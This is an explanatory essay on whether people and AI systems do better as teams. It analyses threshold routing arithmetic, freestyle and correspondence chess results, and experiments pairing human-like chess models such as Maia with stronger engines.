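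*The person has to be better than the AI on the cases it hands over.* The person's overall accuracy can't establish this, because a case that is hard for the AI, such as a blurred scan, may be hard for the person too. A person who got 69 of the cases the AI was confident about right, and only 11 of those it was unsure about, would still score 80 alone, but the team would score 87, one less than the AI alone. Only a trial on the cases the AI is unsure about can show whether the person does better on them.

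The same comparison determines where to put the threshold. If a stricter threshold sent a person ten more cases, and the AI was 90% accurate on those cases and the person 80%, the person would get one fewer right than the AI, on average. Handing over and reading the cases would also take time and effort.

### Whether dividing the work changes the work

These calculations treat the person's accuracy as a fixed number. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, reject that assumption. They argue that lists of who does what can't produce good coordination, because giving part of a job to a machine also changes how people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. They think designers should instead ask how to make people and machines "get along together."

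Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process can expand the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. *Getting the right human-machine mix* (Collins, 2017) quotes a similar warning from Don Norman, a writer on design. When designers automate whatever they can and leave people the rest, Norman says, people have to watch a machine for hours with nothing to do, then respond quickly and correctly when it fails. Collins's example is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after a problem with the airspeed indicators made the autopilot suddenly hand the pilots control of an aircraft that was otherwise working well.

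Routing can change the person's work too. The 80% in the example might come from a test in which the person read all 100 cases. Once routing starts, the person sees only the difficult ones and gets much less practice with ordinary cases, so they could become worse at recognizing what is normal. If their accuracy on the 20 cases fell to 70%, the team's score would drop from 92 to 90. At 60%, the team would do no better than the AI alone, and below that it would do worse.

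Defenders of dividing the work reply that Fitts and colleagues anticipated much of this. They warned that people monitor machines poorly and proposed that machines monitor people instead. They wanted human jobs to be active and interesting, partly because activity maintains skill. They noted that a pilot who relies too much on the autopilot may lose some ability to fly by hand. Critics who treat the 1951 work as only a list overlook these warnings.

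Defenders also point out that someone still has to decide what to automate. Asking how people and machines can work together is useful, but an engineer also needs to know whether the AI or the radiologist should read a particular scan. A radiologist who sees an AI's answer on every case also works differently from before and may lose skills, so these objections to dividing the work apply to integrated teams too.

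The objection is strongest when a person has to take over partway through a task. Fitts and colleagues saw that a controller can't decide well in an emergency without knowing the current and recent traffic situation. A pilot who suddenly gets control of an aircraft has the same problem. Routing separate cases avoids this most dangerous kind of handover, because a radiologist, for example, reads the whole scan from the start. It could still erode skill, though.

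Dekker and Woods are right that a designer can't measure two members separately, divide the work once and assume the numbers will hold. The remedy is to measure the person's accuracy again after the division and adjust the threshold. A team can also give the person some of the AI's confident cases for practice. If the person in the example took ten of these as well as the 20 unsure ones, the expected score would fall from 92 to 90.5, still better than the AI's 88. The team would have to find out whether ten ordinary cases in every hundred would be enough to preserve the person's skill.

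## Whether human-engine chess teams beat engines alone

ZackS's one tournament win can't establish that human-engine teams play better than engines alone. The PAL/CSS series ran seven more times by 2008, and in 2014 and 2017 teams and unaided engines met in large online events with $20,000 in prize money. Engines became much stronger over those years. Teams were still slightly ahead in 2014, though by a margin small enough to be luck, so the results don't support the common claim that engines had overtaken them by then. By 2017 the results no longer separated the best teams from the best engines, and most games ended in draws.

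### Judging the moves of 2005–2008

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, judged the teams by the quality of their moves in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013). He analyzed the games of all eight PAL/CSS tournaments with Stockfish 4, a later and stronger engine. It searched each position to a depth of 19 half-moves (a half-move is one side's turn) and identified the move it rated best. Regan did the same with games that engines had played without human help.

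He then calculated three figures for each performance, such as one entrant's games in one tournament:

- the percentage of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice
- the average error, meaning how much of a pawn's worth of advantage a typical move gave away by Stockfish's evaluation
- the same error scaled to the position, because people, and engines a little less so, make larger errors when one side is already ahead

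For 2005–2008, he had 850 freestyle performances and 849 by engines alone. Half of the engine performances came from international computer events and half from long matches run by CEGT, a group that tests engines. If teams and engines had played equally well, teams would have taken about 50 of the top 100 places. They took 85 on move matching, including eight of the top ten, but slightly fewer than 50 on both kinds of error.

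The result depended on the CEGT engines, which had far lower errors than the engines in the other computer events. Each CEGT engine also got two hours for its first 40 moves, while freestyle players got 60 to 90 minutes for the whole game plus 15 to 30 seconds a move. So the teams' error was close to that of a group of engines, half of which had more time than the teams did.

Move matching can mislead because it counts choosing the second of two equally good moves as a miss, just like a blunder. Suppose a team matches Stockfish on 65 of 100 moves and loses 0.20 of a pawn on each of the other 35, for an average error of 0.07 of a pawn per move. An engine that matches on only 55 moves but loses 0.10 on each of the other 45 has a lower average error, 0.045. Regan's results would look like this if teams found the best move more often but lost more when they missed it, though other patterns would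 fit too.

Matching may also favor teams that compare several engines, since they will tend to play the moves those engines agree on, and a later engine will probably choose the same moves. Regan had a related worry about the first version of his study, from 2010, because he had used the engine Rybka 3 as the judge and many of the teams had played with earlier versions of Rybka. Stockfish was a safer choice because in 2005–2008 only its ancestor, Glaurung, existed.

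Luck also affects a count of top places. If a player's true match rate is 60%, the standard error of the measured rate is about 5 percentage points over 100 moves, the minimum Regan set, and half that over 400. A group with shorter records would therefore fill more of both the top and bottom places by chance. But the same luck should also have lifted teams in the error rankings, and it didn't, so it can't be the main reason for the 85.

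Average error depends on how deeply the judging engine searches. Regan's Stockfish rarely spent more than 20 seconds on a move, much less than the players had. If the benefit of a team's best move appeared only beyond the depth Stockfish searched, the move would be counted as an error. Regan compares his method to a net that can still measure how densely particles fill the water, even though most of them slip through the holes. That is reasonable for the overall quality of play but less reassuring for the rare deep move, which is where a person might have helped.

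When Regan added the engine events of the next five years, the teams kept their lead on matching and moved toward an even share on error. That is a respectable result compared with newer programs. But most of the games were teams against teams or engines against engines, and we can't tell from move quality who would have won if the teams had played the engines.

### The Freestyle Battle of 2014

The Freestyle Battle, held on the InfinityChess server from February to April 2014, included both human-engine teams and engines playing alone. Its tournament director reported on it in *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014). Thirty entrants each played all the others, with 90 minutes per game plus 15 seconds a move. Before every round, they could enter their moves by hand, which made them a team, or let an engine play automatically using a prepared book of openings. Sixteen always played as teams.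 Nine mostly did, but sometimes left an engine to play when they had other obligations. Three usually used an engine alone, and two always did.

After 18 of the 29 rounds, teams and engines had met 96 times. The teams had won 24 games, drawn 59 and lost 13, for a score of 53½ to 42½. The Elo formula turns that into a rating difference:

400 × log₁₀(53.5 / 42.5) ≈ 40 points

Two equally strong sides would each expect 48 points, so the teams were 5.5 points over. How much would chance alone move the total? If the games were independent, the calculation is:

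variance per game = (24 × 1² + 59 × 0.5²) / 96 − 0.557² ≈ 0.093

standard error of the total = √(96 × 0.093) ≈ 3.0 points

The teams' lead was therefore about 1.8 standard errors. If the two sides were equally strong, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur about 7% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the rating difference runs from 3 points in the engines' favor to 84 in the teams' favor. It should be a little wider, because the same few entrants accounted for most of the engine games, so the results weren't fully independent.

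The draw for colors also helped the teams. They had White, the side that moves first, in 54 of the 96 games:

| Teams playing | Games | Won | Drew | Lost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 54 | 20 | 30 | 4 | 65% |
| Black | 42 | 4 | 29 | 9 | 44% |

Giving each color equal weight brings the teams' score down to 54.4%, a lead of about 31 Elo points and 1.5 standard errors.

Twenty of the 24 wins came with White, and Nickel concluded that the teams' advantage lay mainly in the opening and almost vanished when they got nothing from it. An automatic engine with a fixed opening book is easy to prepare for. *Portrait of Alvin Alcala* describes how Alcala, who went on to finish second, did this. After another team beat the automatic entrant Akhtar in the French Defense, he prepared for the same opening and chose a line that he thought gave better winning chances against engines. Such preparation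 is a real human contribution, but much of it happens before the game, and it exploits weaknesses in the opponent's book as much as in its engine.

The score also depended on which engine the teams faced:

| Engine playing alone | Games | Teams won | Drew | Teams lost | Teams' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 48 | 14 | 26 | 8 | 56% |
| Cryptic | 30 | 4 | 22 | 4 | 50% |
| Houdini 4 | 13 | 5 | 8 | 0 | 69% |
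| Komodo | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 50% |

Cryptic, a private engine from Abu Dhabi, ran on some of the most powerful computers in the event. The teams were about 58 Elo points ahead of the other three engines combined but even with Cryptic. The result against Cryptic matters most for any claim of synergy, although with 30 games the true difference could be as much as about 65 points either way. Hardware may also have favored the teams. Entrants usually ran analysis on two PCs, so part of their lead over Stockfish may have come from the second computer rather than the person using it.

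None of the four engines had a winning score against the teams, so engines had not overtaken teams by spring 2014. The teams were probably a little stronger than the ordinary engines of the day and had no visible advantage over the best-equipped one.

The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014) lists Intagrand, a team made up of the English player Anson Williams and his helpers, in first place with 20½ points out of 29, a point ahead of Alcala. The final standings don't separate games played by teams from games played by engines, so we can't use them to extend the 18-round tally to the end of the tournament.

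### What the person added and what it cost

A game from round 9 shows how a person could help the engines, although the player in this case failed to. Erdogan Günes, playing Black against William Fuller, could either move his rook and reach a level endgame or give a queen check that kept up his attack. His engines rated the check as roughly a draw, so he chose the endgame, but the check would have won. While Günes was thinking, Fuller noticed his own copy of Komodo analyzing the check and saw how strong it was.

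The engines struggled because the win depended on a rook sacrifice that brought a gain only about ten moves later. In later tests on a four-core PC, Stockfish needed three minutes to find the check from the original position, Komodo seven, and Houdini 80. But when someone entered the next few moves by hand, Stockfish found the sacrifice in about half a minute. ZackS had used the same method in 2005 to get around the horizon effect. Günes trusted what his screen showed and lost half a point that he would have gained by entering the moves himself.

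Teams could also compare programs and divide up the analysis, as ZackS had done, but Nickel lists disadvantages too. Operating the engines takes time, and helpers have to coordinate. An engine playing alone gains 15 seconds with each instant move from its opening book. It also calculates without interruption during the opponent's turn, so it can often answer an expected move at once. A human-engine team has to make up for all these disadvantages before it shows any synergy.

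Juan Molina, who finished sixth in the tournament, reviewed its games for results that had little to do with chess strength in *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders* (Molina, 2014). He found five games in which an accident clearly changed the outcome. In two of them, a player's mouse slipped and put the queen on the wrong square. In the other three, an entrant's mistaken input allowed checkmate, an engine bug skipped a sequence of moves, and a player lost an endgame that was a known draw.

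He set aside ten more games in which the accident mattered but it was less clear what the result should have been. One player resigned in a slightly worse position, apparently because he was short of time and assumed he had blundered. An engine caused at least one of the accidents, when a Stockfish entrant ruined its position just after leaving its opening book. Nobody could reproduce the move afterwards.

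Fifteen games are only about 3% of the 435 scheduled, but wins were scarce. When Molina removed the accidents, the performance gaps between the third-placed player on his list and the top two shrank to 20 and 30 Elo points. In the match between teams and engines, a slip that turns a draw into a loss changes the margin by one point, and the teams' total margin after 18 rounds was 11 points.

Whether to exclude mouse slips depends on what the comparison is for. A test of whether a person can improve on an engine's choice of move should exclude them, since dropping a queen on the wrong square isn't a judgment about chess. But someone deciding whether to enter a tournament with a person or without one should count every slip, because an engine connected directly to the server can't make that kind of mistake.

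### The 2017 tour

InfinityChess held another $20,000 event, the Ultimate Challenge Tour, in spring 2017. This time there were about 60 entrants, and teams were in the minority. Molina, who plays as Ozymandias and used an engine alone in most of his games, published his own performance ratings as Ozymandias, in *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, a forum thread. These are the ten highest after 20 rounds, counting only entrants with at least 18 games in the same mode:

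| Entrant | Playing as | Points | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zor | Engine | 11½ / 20 | 2600 |
| Soloman | Engine | 11½ / 20 | 2594 |
| Thomas_A_Anderson | Team | 11 / 20 | 2589 |
| EtaoinShrdlu | Team | 11 / 20 | 2588 |
| Regina_H.Milch | Team | 10½ / 19 | 2587 |
| Deepthroat | Team | 11 / 20 | 2578 |
| Ozymandias | Engine | 9½ / 18 | 2577 |
| Akhtar | Engine | 10½ / 20 | 2568 |
| Woodrun | Engine | 11 / 20 | 2566 |
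| Victorious | Team | 10½ / 20 | 2562 |

The list has five engines and five teams, and only 38 rating points separate the first from the last. With nine in ten games drawn, the standard error of one entrant's rating over 20 games is about 25 points, so the order means very little. For example, Soloman was second on this list and eventually tied for first place on points, but Molina's final calculation ranked its performance 17th.

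The ratings need some care because they are one participant's adjusted figures. Molina left out forfeits and disconnections, and he counted a game decided by a blunder as a draw unless the winner already had a clear advantage. This is sensible for measuring the quality of play, but it discounts slips that teams can make and automatic engines can't. The team and engine labels are also uncertain, since Molina checked the records and found eight cases in which the server had listed a team as an engine or the reverse.

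However, the three lowest-rated entrants with at least 18 games in one mode were all teams. They may have had weak computers, but having a person involved still doesn't guarantee that a team will do as well as a strong engine.

Participants drew conclusions in another thread, *$20,000 ICUC*. Molina, writing again as Ozymandias, agreed that a team plays better than an engine but called the difference negligible. His final calculation put two teams barely ahead of the best engines. He wrote that playing as a team had become "more a question of style than one of strength". Thomas Zipproth, who maintains a large computer-analyzed book of openings, thought that most wins had come from errors in opening books or from games against a small group of weak entrants.

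Patrik Schoupal, the player behind EtaoinShrdlu, had been among the most successful team players for a decade. He went further in the same *$20,000 ICUC* thread, writing that people could no longer suggest anything the engines didn't already see. He was thinking of giving up. Jef Kaan, another participant, disagreed. He believed he still scored better as part of a team because he chose his own openings and could pick an aggressive move from several that the engines rated equally. Molina looked at two wins that he took to be Kaan's and credited both largely to the opponents' poor opening choices.

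According to Ozymandias, more than 90% of games in an InfinityChess event for engines that August were drawn, even though each side had only 12 minutes. The high draw rate therefore didn't depend on human involvement.

### Correspondence chess

If people still had something to add, slow chess ought to be the place to find it. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets players use engines, and they have an average of about five days for each move. Its world championship final usually has 17 players, who play 136 games over two or three years. The winning scores have drifted down toward an even 8 out of 16:

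| Final | Dates | Winning score out of 16 | Winner's wins | Champions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24th | 2009–2011 | 11 | 6 | 1 |
| 29th | 2015–2018 | 9½ | 3 | 1 |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 9 | 2 | 1, on tie-break |
| 33rd | 2022–2025 | 8½ | 1 | 10 |

The first two rows come from ICCF's own tables, *World Championship 24 Final* and *World Championship 29 Final*. The 31st final had already ended with three joint champions before the 32nd, according to the encyclopedia article *World Correspondence Chess Championship*.

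The American player Jon Edwards won the 32nd final. His article about it, *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (Edwards, 2023), includes the full table of results. Seventeen of the 136 games had a winner. Steffen Bock lost 13 of those and drew his other three games. Of the 120 games that didn't involve Bock, four had a winner. Edwards tied with three others on 9 points and won the title on the tie-break.

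The 33rd final ended in August 2025 with 126 draws and ten wins, according to Tani (2025) in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*. All ten wins came from the sudden death of one player, the former champion Aleksandr Dronov, rather than from better play. The ten opponents who received those wins share the title. Dronov's other six opponents had already drawn with him and finished half a point behind.

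Lower-level events show the same trend. ICCF's *New Individual Tournaments 2024-2025* (2025) lists eleven gold medalists in one veterans' final. In *ELO rating*, a thread on the chess site Lichess, one poster counted 136 draws and one decisive game in the 2024 Candidates event, and no decisive games among the 13 finished by then in the 34th championship final. The variant Chess960 shuffles the pieces at the start, which removes most opening preparation, but organizers still struggle to separate the players. *70th ICCF Jubilee Chess 960 World Cup (server) final* (2026) reports that a seven-player final that finished in June 2026 needed an extra tie-break, which favored the player with the lower rating.

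### Edwards's case for the human player

Edwards insists that he owed his title to more than better computers. He describes his new opening ideas and long maneuvers as "computer checked but human inspired and directed". His best example comes from a game against Evgeny Lobanov, then the Russian correspondence champion, in a tournament that began in 2017. On move 12 Edwards, playing White, made a bishop move that engines rejected even after days of analysis, because it appeared to lose a knight. But a few moves later he could sacrifice the bishop and force a win, which the engines confirmed once he had them start from that later position. Edwards was unusually well placed to think of the idea because he had written a book about that sacrifice.

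Edwards's main example from the final is a 119-move game against Sergey Osipov. He wanted to force Osipov to advance a particular pawn, and spent some 40 moves shuffling his pieces to do it. Throughout, the engines gave a dozen or more moves the same score, even though he let them run for five days or longer on each move, so he couldn't use the scores to identify which move served the plan. Osipov advanced the pawn on move 71, but the game ended in a draw.

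That game makes Edwards's claim about planning believable, but it also shows why the claim is hard to test. A person chose a plan that changed the course of the game but not its result. The wins Edwards analyzes in the article all come from events that started between 2014 and 2017, before today's engines. He says that when he had Black in the final, he let the computer find the draw.

Hardware also complicates Edwards's argument. He owns two servers that can evaluate nearly 100 million positions a second. He attributes the Russian team's poor finish in the correspondence olympiad mainly to sanctions, which kept its players from buying powerful computers. If he is right about the sanctions, computing power can decide results even among experienced players, so success in these events is weak evidence of human skill.

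### What a draw can hide

Strong players have long suspected that chess is a draw with best play, and the recent results make this look very likely. If so, a small mistake doesn't change the result. According to the engine testers in the Lichess thread, White needs an advantage of about one pawn to win roughly half the time. Suppose an engine alone lets its position slip by 0.4 of a pawn over a game, and a team by only 0.2. The team plays better chess, but neither is in danger of losing and nearly all their games end in draws, so the person's contribution has no effect on the score.

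The arithmetic of draws also squeezes rating differences. Even a side that never loses can score no more than:

highest possible score = ½ + ½ × (1 − share of games drawn)

If 90% of games are drawn, a side that wins all the others scores 55%, which is a lead of about 35 Elo points. If 99% are drawn, it scores 50.5%, a lead of about 3.5 points. A small gap between teams and engines in 2017 therefore doesn't prove that the two played almost equally well.

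But the results would look the same if people added nothing. An entrant who copied the engine's first choice on every move would also draw nearly every game, and no one could tell that entrant from Edwards by the tables. Correspondence results also can't measure synergy, because they only compare teams with other teams. Everyone is free to use an engine, and no engine openly enters on its own.

Some of the few decisive games suggest that the person has become a liability. The Lichess posters disagreed about a qualifying game lost by a player who had an engine and days to think. One took the loss as proof that engines could still improve. Another pointed out that even Lichess's weak built-in engine immediately identified the losing move as a blunder, so the player must have ignored the engine or never consulted it. The only decisive game in the Candidates event was also decided by a move that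 wasn't among the engine's top five suggestions.

Engine testers have solved a version of this problem by starting games from deliberately unbalanced openings, in which one side is about a pawn ahead and equally likely to win or draw. Each pair of engines plays every opening twice, swapping sides. If the side with the advantage wins both games, or neither, the engines tie. An engine that wins with the advantage and draws without it has played better. This method still detects progress that no longer shows in games from the normal starting position. A match between teams and engines under the same rules could show whether people still contribute. The 2017 participants discussed using set openings to reduce the number of draws, but they couldn't agree on how to choose them.

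An even simpler test would be to enter a plain engine in a correspondence tournament. Edwards dismisses the idea that anyone could draw with correspondence masters by running Stockfish on a laptop: "let them prove it". One of the Lichess posters predicted that Stockfish would draw every game if given three minutes a move, but didn't know anyone willing to try it. Until somebody does, the safest conclusion is that any remaining human advantage is too small to affect results from the normal starting position, though it may not be zero.

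### Programs that choose between engines

According to Tyler Cowen in Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), a program now decides which engine to follow when engines disagree. In freestyle teams, that was usually the person's job. Cowen thought choosing between engines stopped making sense once single engines became strong enough, but then became useful again because engines such as Stockfish and DeepMind's AlphaZero work on quite different principles.

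As an example, Cowen quotes an article by Steven Ornes in *Wired* about a system built by Tom Zahavy and colleagues. They started with AlphaZero and combined up to ten decision-making systems, each trained to favor a different strategy. If one approach got stuck, the program switched to another. The combined system played better than AlphaZero alone and also did better on a type of puzzle, devised by the mathematician Roger Penrose, that is hard for conventional chess programs.

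ZackS had compared engines by hand. The newer result shows that programs with different strengths can be stronger together without a person's help. But Zahavy's group compared its system with AlphaZero, not with a skilled person choosing among the same ten systems, so nobody knows whether the system or the person would choose better.

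## Chess experiments that vary how the moves are shared

Tournament entrants picked their own partners, computers and methods, so their results can't isolate the effect of how the moves were shared. An experiment can keep the same two players and change only who decides what. Few researchers have tried this. When Ciancarini and Pareschi mapped 84 recent lines of chess research, they found only seven that evaluated how well people and AI complement each other, and none of the seven involved a language model.

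The largest experiments replace the person with a program, because people can't play thousands of games for a study. The usual stand-in is Maia, a family of neural networks trained on millions of online games to predict the move a person of a given rating would play. Maia predicts the person's actual move more than half the time, although a position has over 30 legal moves on average.

### Choosing between two players' moves

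Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025), in *Modeling the Centaur*, paired a Maia model of 1900-rated players with Leela, an open-source engine that learned only by playing itself. Each proposed a move in every position without searching ahead, and when the two moves differed, a selector picked one.

In the first experiment, Maia and Leela were about equally strong, and their opponent was Stockfish on a very shallow search. Each team played 1,000 games:

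| Who made the choice | Score per game | Synergy |
|---|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.35 | |
| Maia alone | 0.40 | |
| Stockfish as selector, shallow search | 0.48 | +0.08 |
| Stockfish as selector, best result with deeper search | 0.50 | +0.10 |
| Learned selector | 0.54 | +0.14 |
| Near-ideal selector | 0.80 | +0.40 |

Picking at random gave a score between Maia's and Leela's, so mixing two styles of play didn't help by itself. The learned selector's gain over Maia alone was equivalent to about 100 Elo points.

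Stronger selectors were not much better at choosing between the proposed moves. At its deepest search, the Stockfish selector would have scored 0.94 by playing its own moves, but it could barely raise the team's score to 0.50. Shoresh and Loewenstein suspect that it helped so little because it scored each proposal as if it would play the rest of the game itself, when the later moves also had to come from Maia and Leela.

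Suppose Stockfish would go on to score 0.90 after a sharp move and 0.75 after a simple one, so it selects the sharp move. But the sharp move needs a precise follow-up, which the team finds only 40% of the time. If the team scores 0.90 when it finds the follow-up and 0.20 when it doesn't, the sharp move is worth:

0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.48

If the team would score 0.60 after the simple move, the selector should have chosen that one.

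The learned selector started with no knowledge of chess. Whenever the two players disagreed in a training game, the researchers played out both moves, with the current version of the selector choosing between the players' moves for the rest of the game, and trained the next version on the results. The selector was a routing rule because its only input was the position, not the proposed moves. The team would play exactly the same moves if only the selected player looked at each position. In this experiment, routing did better than having a much stronger player compare both proposed moves.

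The result is narrow because the selector learned to choose between only these two players against one opponent. The result also didn't yield a rule that a person could apply. Shoresh and Loewenstein compared the positions the selector gave to Maia with those it gave to Leela on features such as material, pawn structure and the number of legal moves, and found only small differences. A selector that used a simple weighted sum of such features chose the same player every time. Tyler Cowen's list of positions in which he might improve on his engine was a similarly simple rule.

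The near-ideal selector shows how much a team could gain from better choices, but no team could use it in a real game. It played out each proposed move against a copy of the actual opponent, with the better team member making the remaining moves, then chose the move that led to the better result. Part of its large gain must come from knowing how the opponent would reply. Two ordinary engines with different styles might also gain a lot from such foresight, so the 0.40 doesn't measure what a humanlike player adds.

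### When one member is much weaker

Shoresh and Loewenstein then kept Maia the same and replaced Leela with three successively stronger versions, strengthening the opponent to match. Both the learned selector and the Stockfish selector still produced synergy when the gap between the partners was smallest, though the Stockfish selector now did better. Neither selector produced synergy at the two larger gaps.

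The near-ideal selector still produced large gains in the most unequal team, though it rarely chose Maia's move. The weaker player therefore seems to help in only a few important decisions, which are hard to learn to recognize because they are so rare. Timing also matters when a stronger engine helps a weaker one. In engine-only simulations in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (Keren, 2026), one well-timed move from a stronger engine raised a weak engine's score more than five moves at random moments did.

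These unequal teams are closer to a person with a modern engine than the equal team is. The experiment suggests that a weaker partner can still suggest better moves when the available selectors can no longer identify them. But it tested only a choice between two finished proposals. The players couldn't analyze a line together, as ZackS did, so the results don't show whether closer collaboration would have found more.

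### Engines that suit a weaker partner

Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, asked what kind of engine makes a good partner for a weak player. They used a superhuman version of Leela and a Maia model of 1100-rated players, who are stronger than only about a fifth of the players on Lichess. The two shared the moves in one of two ways:

- *Random alternation.* Before every move, a coin toss decides which partner plays it, and they can't consult. Each partner owns whole moves, as in a side-by-side team, but inherits whatever position the other has left.
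- *Hand and brain.* The stronger partner, the "brain", names a type of piece, such as a knight. The weaker one, the "hand", chooses a move with a piece of that type. Both contribute to every move, but each has a fixed part and the only message between them is the name of a piece.

The researchers built three engines to replace Leela as the stronger partner. The first, Tree, searches ahead using only Maia's own predictions and evaluations, so it concentrates on the futures Maia considers likely. Expector uses models of the other players to work out which choice gives the best average result over the next move or two. The third, Attuned, is Leela after extra training on games between Leela–Maia teams. Each new pair then played an ordinary Leela–Maia pair in the same format:

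| Maia's partner | Score, random alternation | Score, hand and brain | Partner's own score against Leela in normal chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 60% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14% |
| Attuned | 55% | 55% | 12.5% or 4.5%, depending on the version |
| A second Maia | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0% |

All three new engines were far weaker than Leela at normal chess but were better partners. Weakness alone doesn't explain this, because a second Maia was a terrible partner.

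In random alternation, Expector's moves lost an average of 1.37 percentage points of winning chances, slightly more than the opposing Leela's 1.16. But Expector's partner lost only 3.37 points per move, while Leela's partner lost 4.21. Some of that difference came from traps Expector set for the opposing Maia. A version of Expector that only set traps scored 62.5%, and one that only tried to help its partner scored 57%. Most work has no opponent to trap, so the 57% is the better guide to what adapting to a partner can achieve.

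In the hand-and-brain games, naming only the piece often failed to convey the intended move. When Leela was the brain, the hand would have chosen the intended move anyway 44% of the time. On another 20% of moves, naming the piece led the hand to switch to the intended move, which saved an average of 5.4 points of winning chances. On the remaining 36%, the hand played a different move, for example by moving the right knight to the wrong square. With Tree as the brain, such mismatches fell to 24%. Human players also adjust to their partners. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that as the brain he often picks a weaker move that suits his partner better.

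Splitting a move can also weaken play. Maia scored 40% against the Leela–Maia hand-and-brain team when it chose every move by itself, but only 27.5% when a second Maia acted as its brain. Some of that drop may come from differences in how randomly the two versions chose moves. The 40% score also means that having a superhuman engine name the pieces improved Maia's play by only about 70 Elo points, so cooperating on every move helps little if the partners can't explain their thinking to each other.

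As in correspondence chess, matches between teams can't show synergy. Leela alone would surely beat a team in which an 1100-rated player makes half the moves. The experiment is about how to get the most from a weaker partner who must take part.

### People playing hand and brain with an AI

In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025) had human players use the hand-and-brain format and let them choose their role before every move. They recruited 21 members of a chess club, with ratings from 400 to 2200. Each played one full game with Maia as a teammate, against a computer opponent rated close to the player. Maia played at a rating of about 1500, but the players weren't told how strong it was. A webcam tracked where they looked.

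Over 1,167 moves, the players chose to be the hand 609 times and the brain 558 times. They changed roles on 405 moves, or about 35%. Before a change, their gaze ranged more widely over the board.

The moves that followed a switch were also worse. In positions that were not already decided, the team lost an average of 0.79 of a pawn on these turns and 0.60 on the others. After adjusting for differences between players, the increase was about 29%. Switching may have distracted the players, or they may have switched when they were already unsure what to do. Their wandering gaze fits the second explanation, although the positions before the two kinds of turn did not differ significantly on a measure of how critical they were.

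In interviews, many players said they chose to be the hand when they faced too many options, so that Maia would narrow them down. Players often chose to be the brain when they feared a blunder, and one did so to limit the moves "that the AI could screw up". Some tested Maia on obvious moves to see how good it was. One player became convinced that it was playing badly on purpose. Another found being the brain twice the work, because they had to choose a piece and also guess what Maia would do with it.

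The players didn't feel they were part of a good team. On scales from 0 to 6, they rated trust 3.0 and cohesion 2.4 on average. Yang's earlier report on eight players, *Behavioral Insights from Human-AI Collaboration Within Hand-and-Brain Chess*, gives three reasons: Maia's moves didn't match their intentions, it gave no feedback, and choosing a role every turn was tiring.

The teams won 13 games, drew four and lost four, a score of 71%. This doesn't show that teamwork helped, because neither the players nor Maia played the same opponents alone. Maia was also stronger than some of its partners, and the teams always played White. The study is more useful as evidence of why people want to take or give up control. It also suggests that freedom to redivide the work at every step has a drawback.

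A trial in chess clubs found another drawback of leaving control to the user. Students who could ask an AI for help whenever they liked learned less than students who got help only when the system offered it, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* The trial did not measure how well the students and the AI played together.

### Testing the simulations on real players

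A newer trial tested directly whether a simulated player can predict what will help a real one. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, trained a network on 256 million positions from online games to predict both the moves people of each rating would make and the results they would get. With it, they could look for the best single move to give a particular player:

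best move for the player = the move with the highest expected result if that player then finishes the game

Stockfish's best move assumes near-perfect play afterwards, so the two can differ, as with the sharp and simple moves earlier.

In simulations from random positions, playing the move suited to the player instead of Stockfish's move raised the win rate by more than 2 percentage points for 800-rated players, but by only about 0.3 for 2400-rated ones. The suited moves were better for 800-rated players even when the AI supplied half of the moves, but for 2400-rated players only when it supplied no more than about one in 20. An AI that makes most of the moves has less need to adapt to its partner, because the partner has fewer chances to make mistakes.

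Twenty club players then played 600 games between them, each starting just after one of three moves: Stockfish's choice, the suited move, or the move originally played in that position. Detecting differences as small as those in the simulations would have taken tens of thousands of games, so the researchers used positions where the network predicted that the suited move would do at least 20 percentage points better than Stockfish's.

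Among players rated below 2000, the suited move did significantly better than both alternatives. This is the best evidence from real players that an AI should sometimes pass up its own best move when a person has to continue from it. This finding applies to work that passes from the AI to a person partway through, not to work made up of separate cases, such as reading scans. The players couldn't refuse the move, so the trial doesn't show whether they would have taken it as advice.

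The network predicted the direction of the difference correctly for most players but predicted its size poorly. The suited move's lead over Stockfish's was more than 35 points among the weakest players and disappeared among those rated above 2000. Stronger players apparently found follow-ups that the network predicted they would miss.

Maia has similar limits as a stand-in. Shoresh and Loewenstein tested it for known human biases. It favored captures, checks and castling more than Leela did, as people tend to, but it didn't avoid backward moves, which people often overlook. How well Maia matches a particular person also matters. When Hamade and colleagues replaced the general Maia with models of 23 individual Lichess players, Expector's median score in random alternation fell from 66.5% to 53.3%. With a weakened Stockfish of about the same strength as Maia, it fell to 44%, so Leela would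 have been the better partner.

Simulated players are therefore useful for finding out how a partnership can succeed or fail and choosing what to test on people. They are much less reliable for predicting how large a benefit will be. As partners, the new engines outperformed Leela by 5 to 16.5 points, but the network's forecasts for real players were off by about that much or more. People in the hand-and-brain study also tested their partners, suspected sabotage and got tired of choosing roles, which Maia does not do.

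## Whether the chess result carries over to other work, and for how long

Critics of the chess argument point out that few people are freestyle champions, engines keep improving, and most jobs aren't games. These objections would matter even if freestyle teams had clearly beaten engines every year, and they have led some critics to a third position, that the AI should often work alone.

### Whether an ordinary partner would help

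In Behavioral Scientist's *Don't Touch the Computer*, Jason Collins asks readers to imagine entering a freestyle tournament with a chess program rated 3300. He thinks almost none of them would improve their chances by overruling it. The freestyle results came from a few skilled enthusiasts, but a company that gives an AI to its whole staff will be pairing it mostly with people of ordinary skill.

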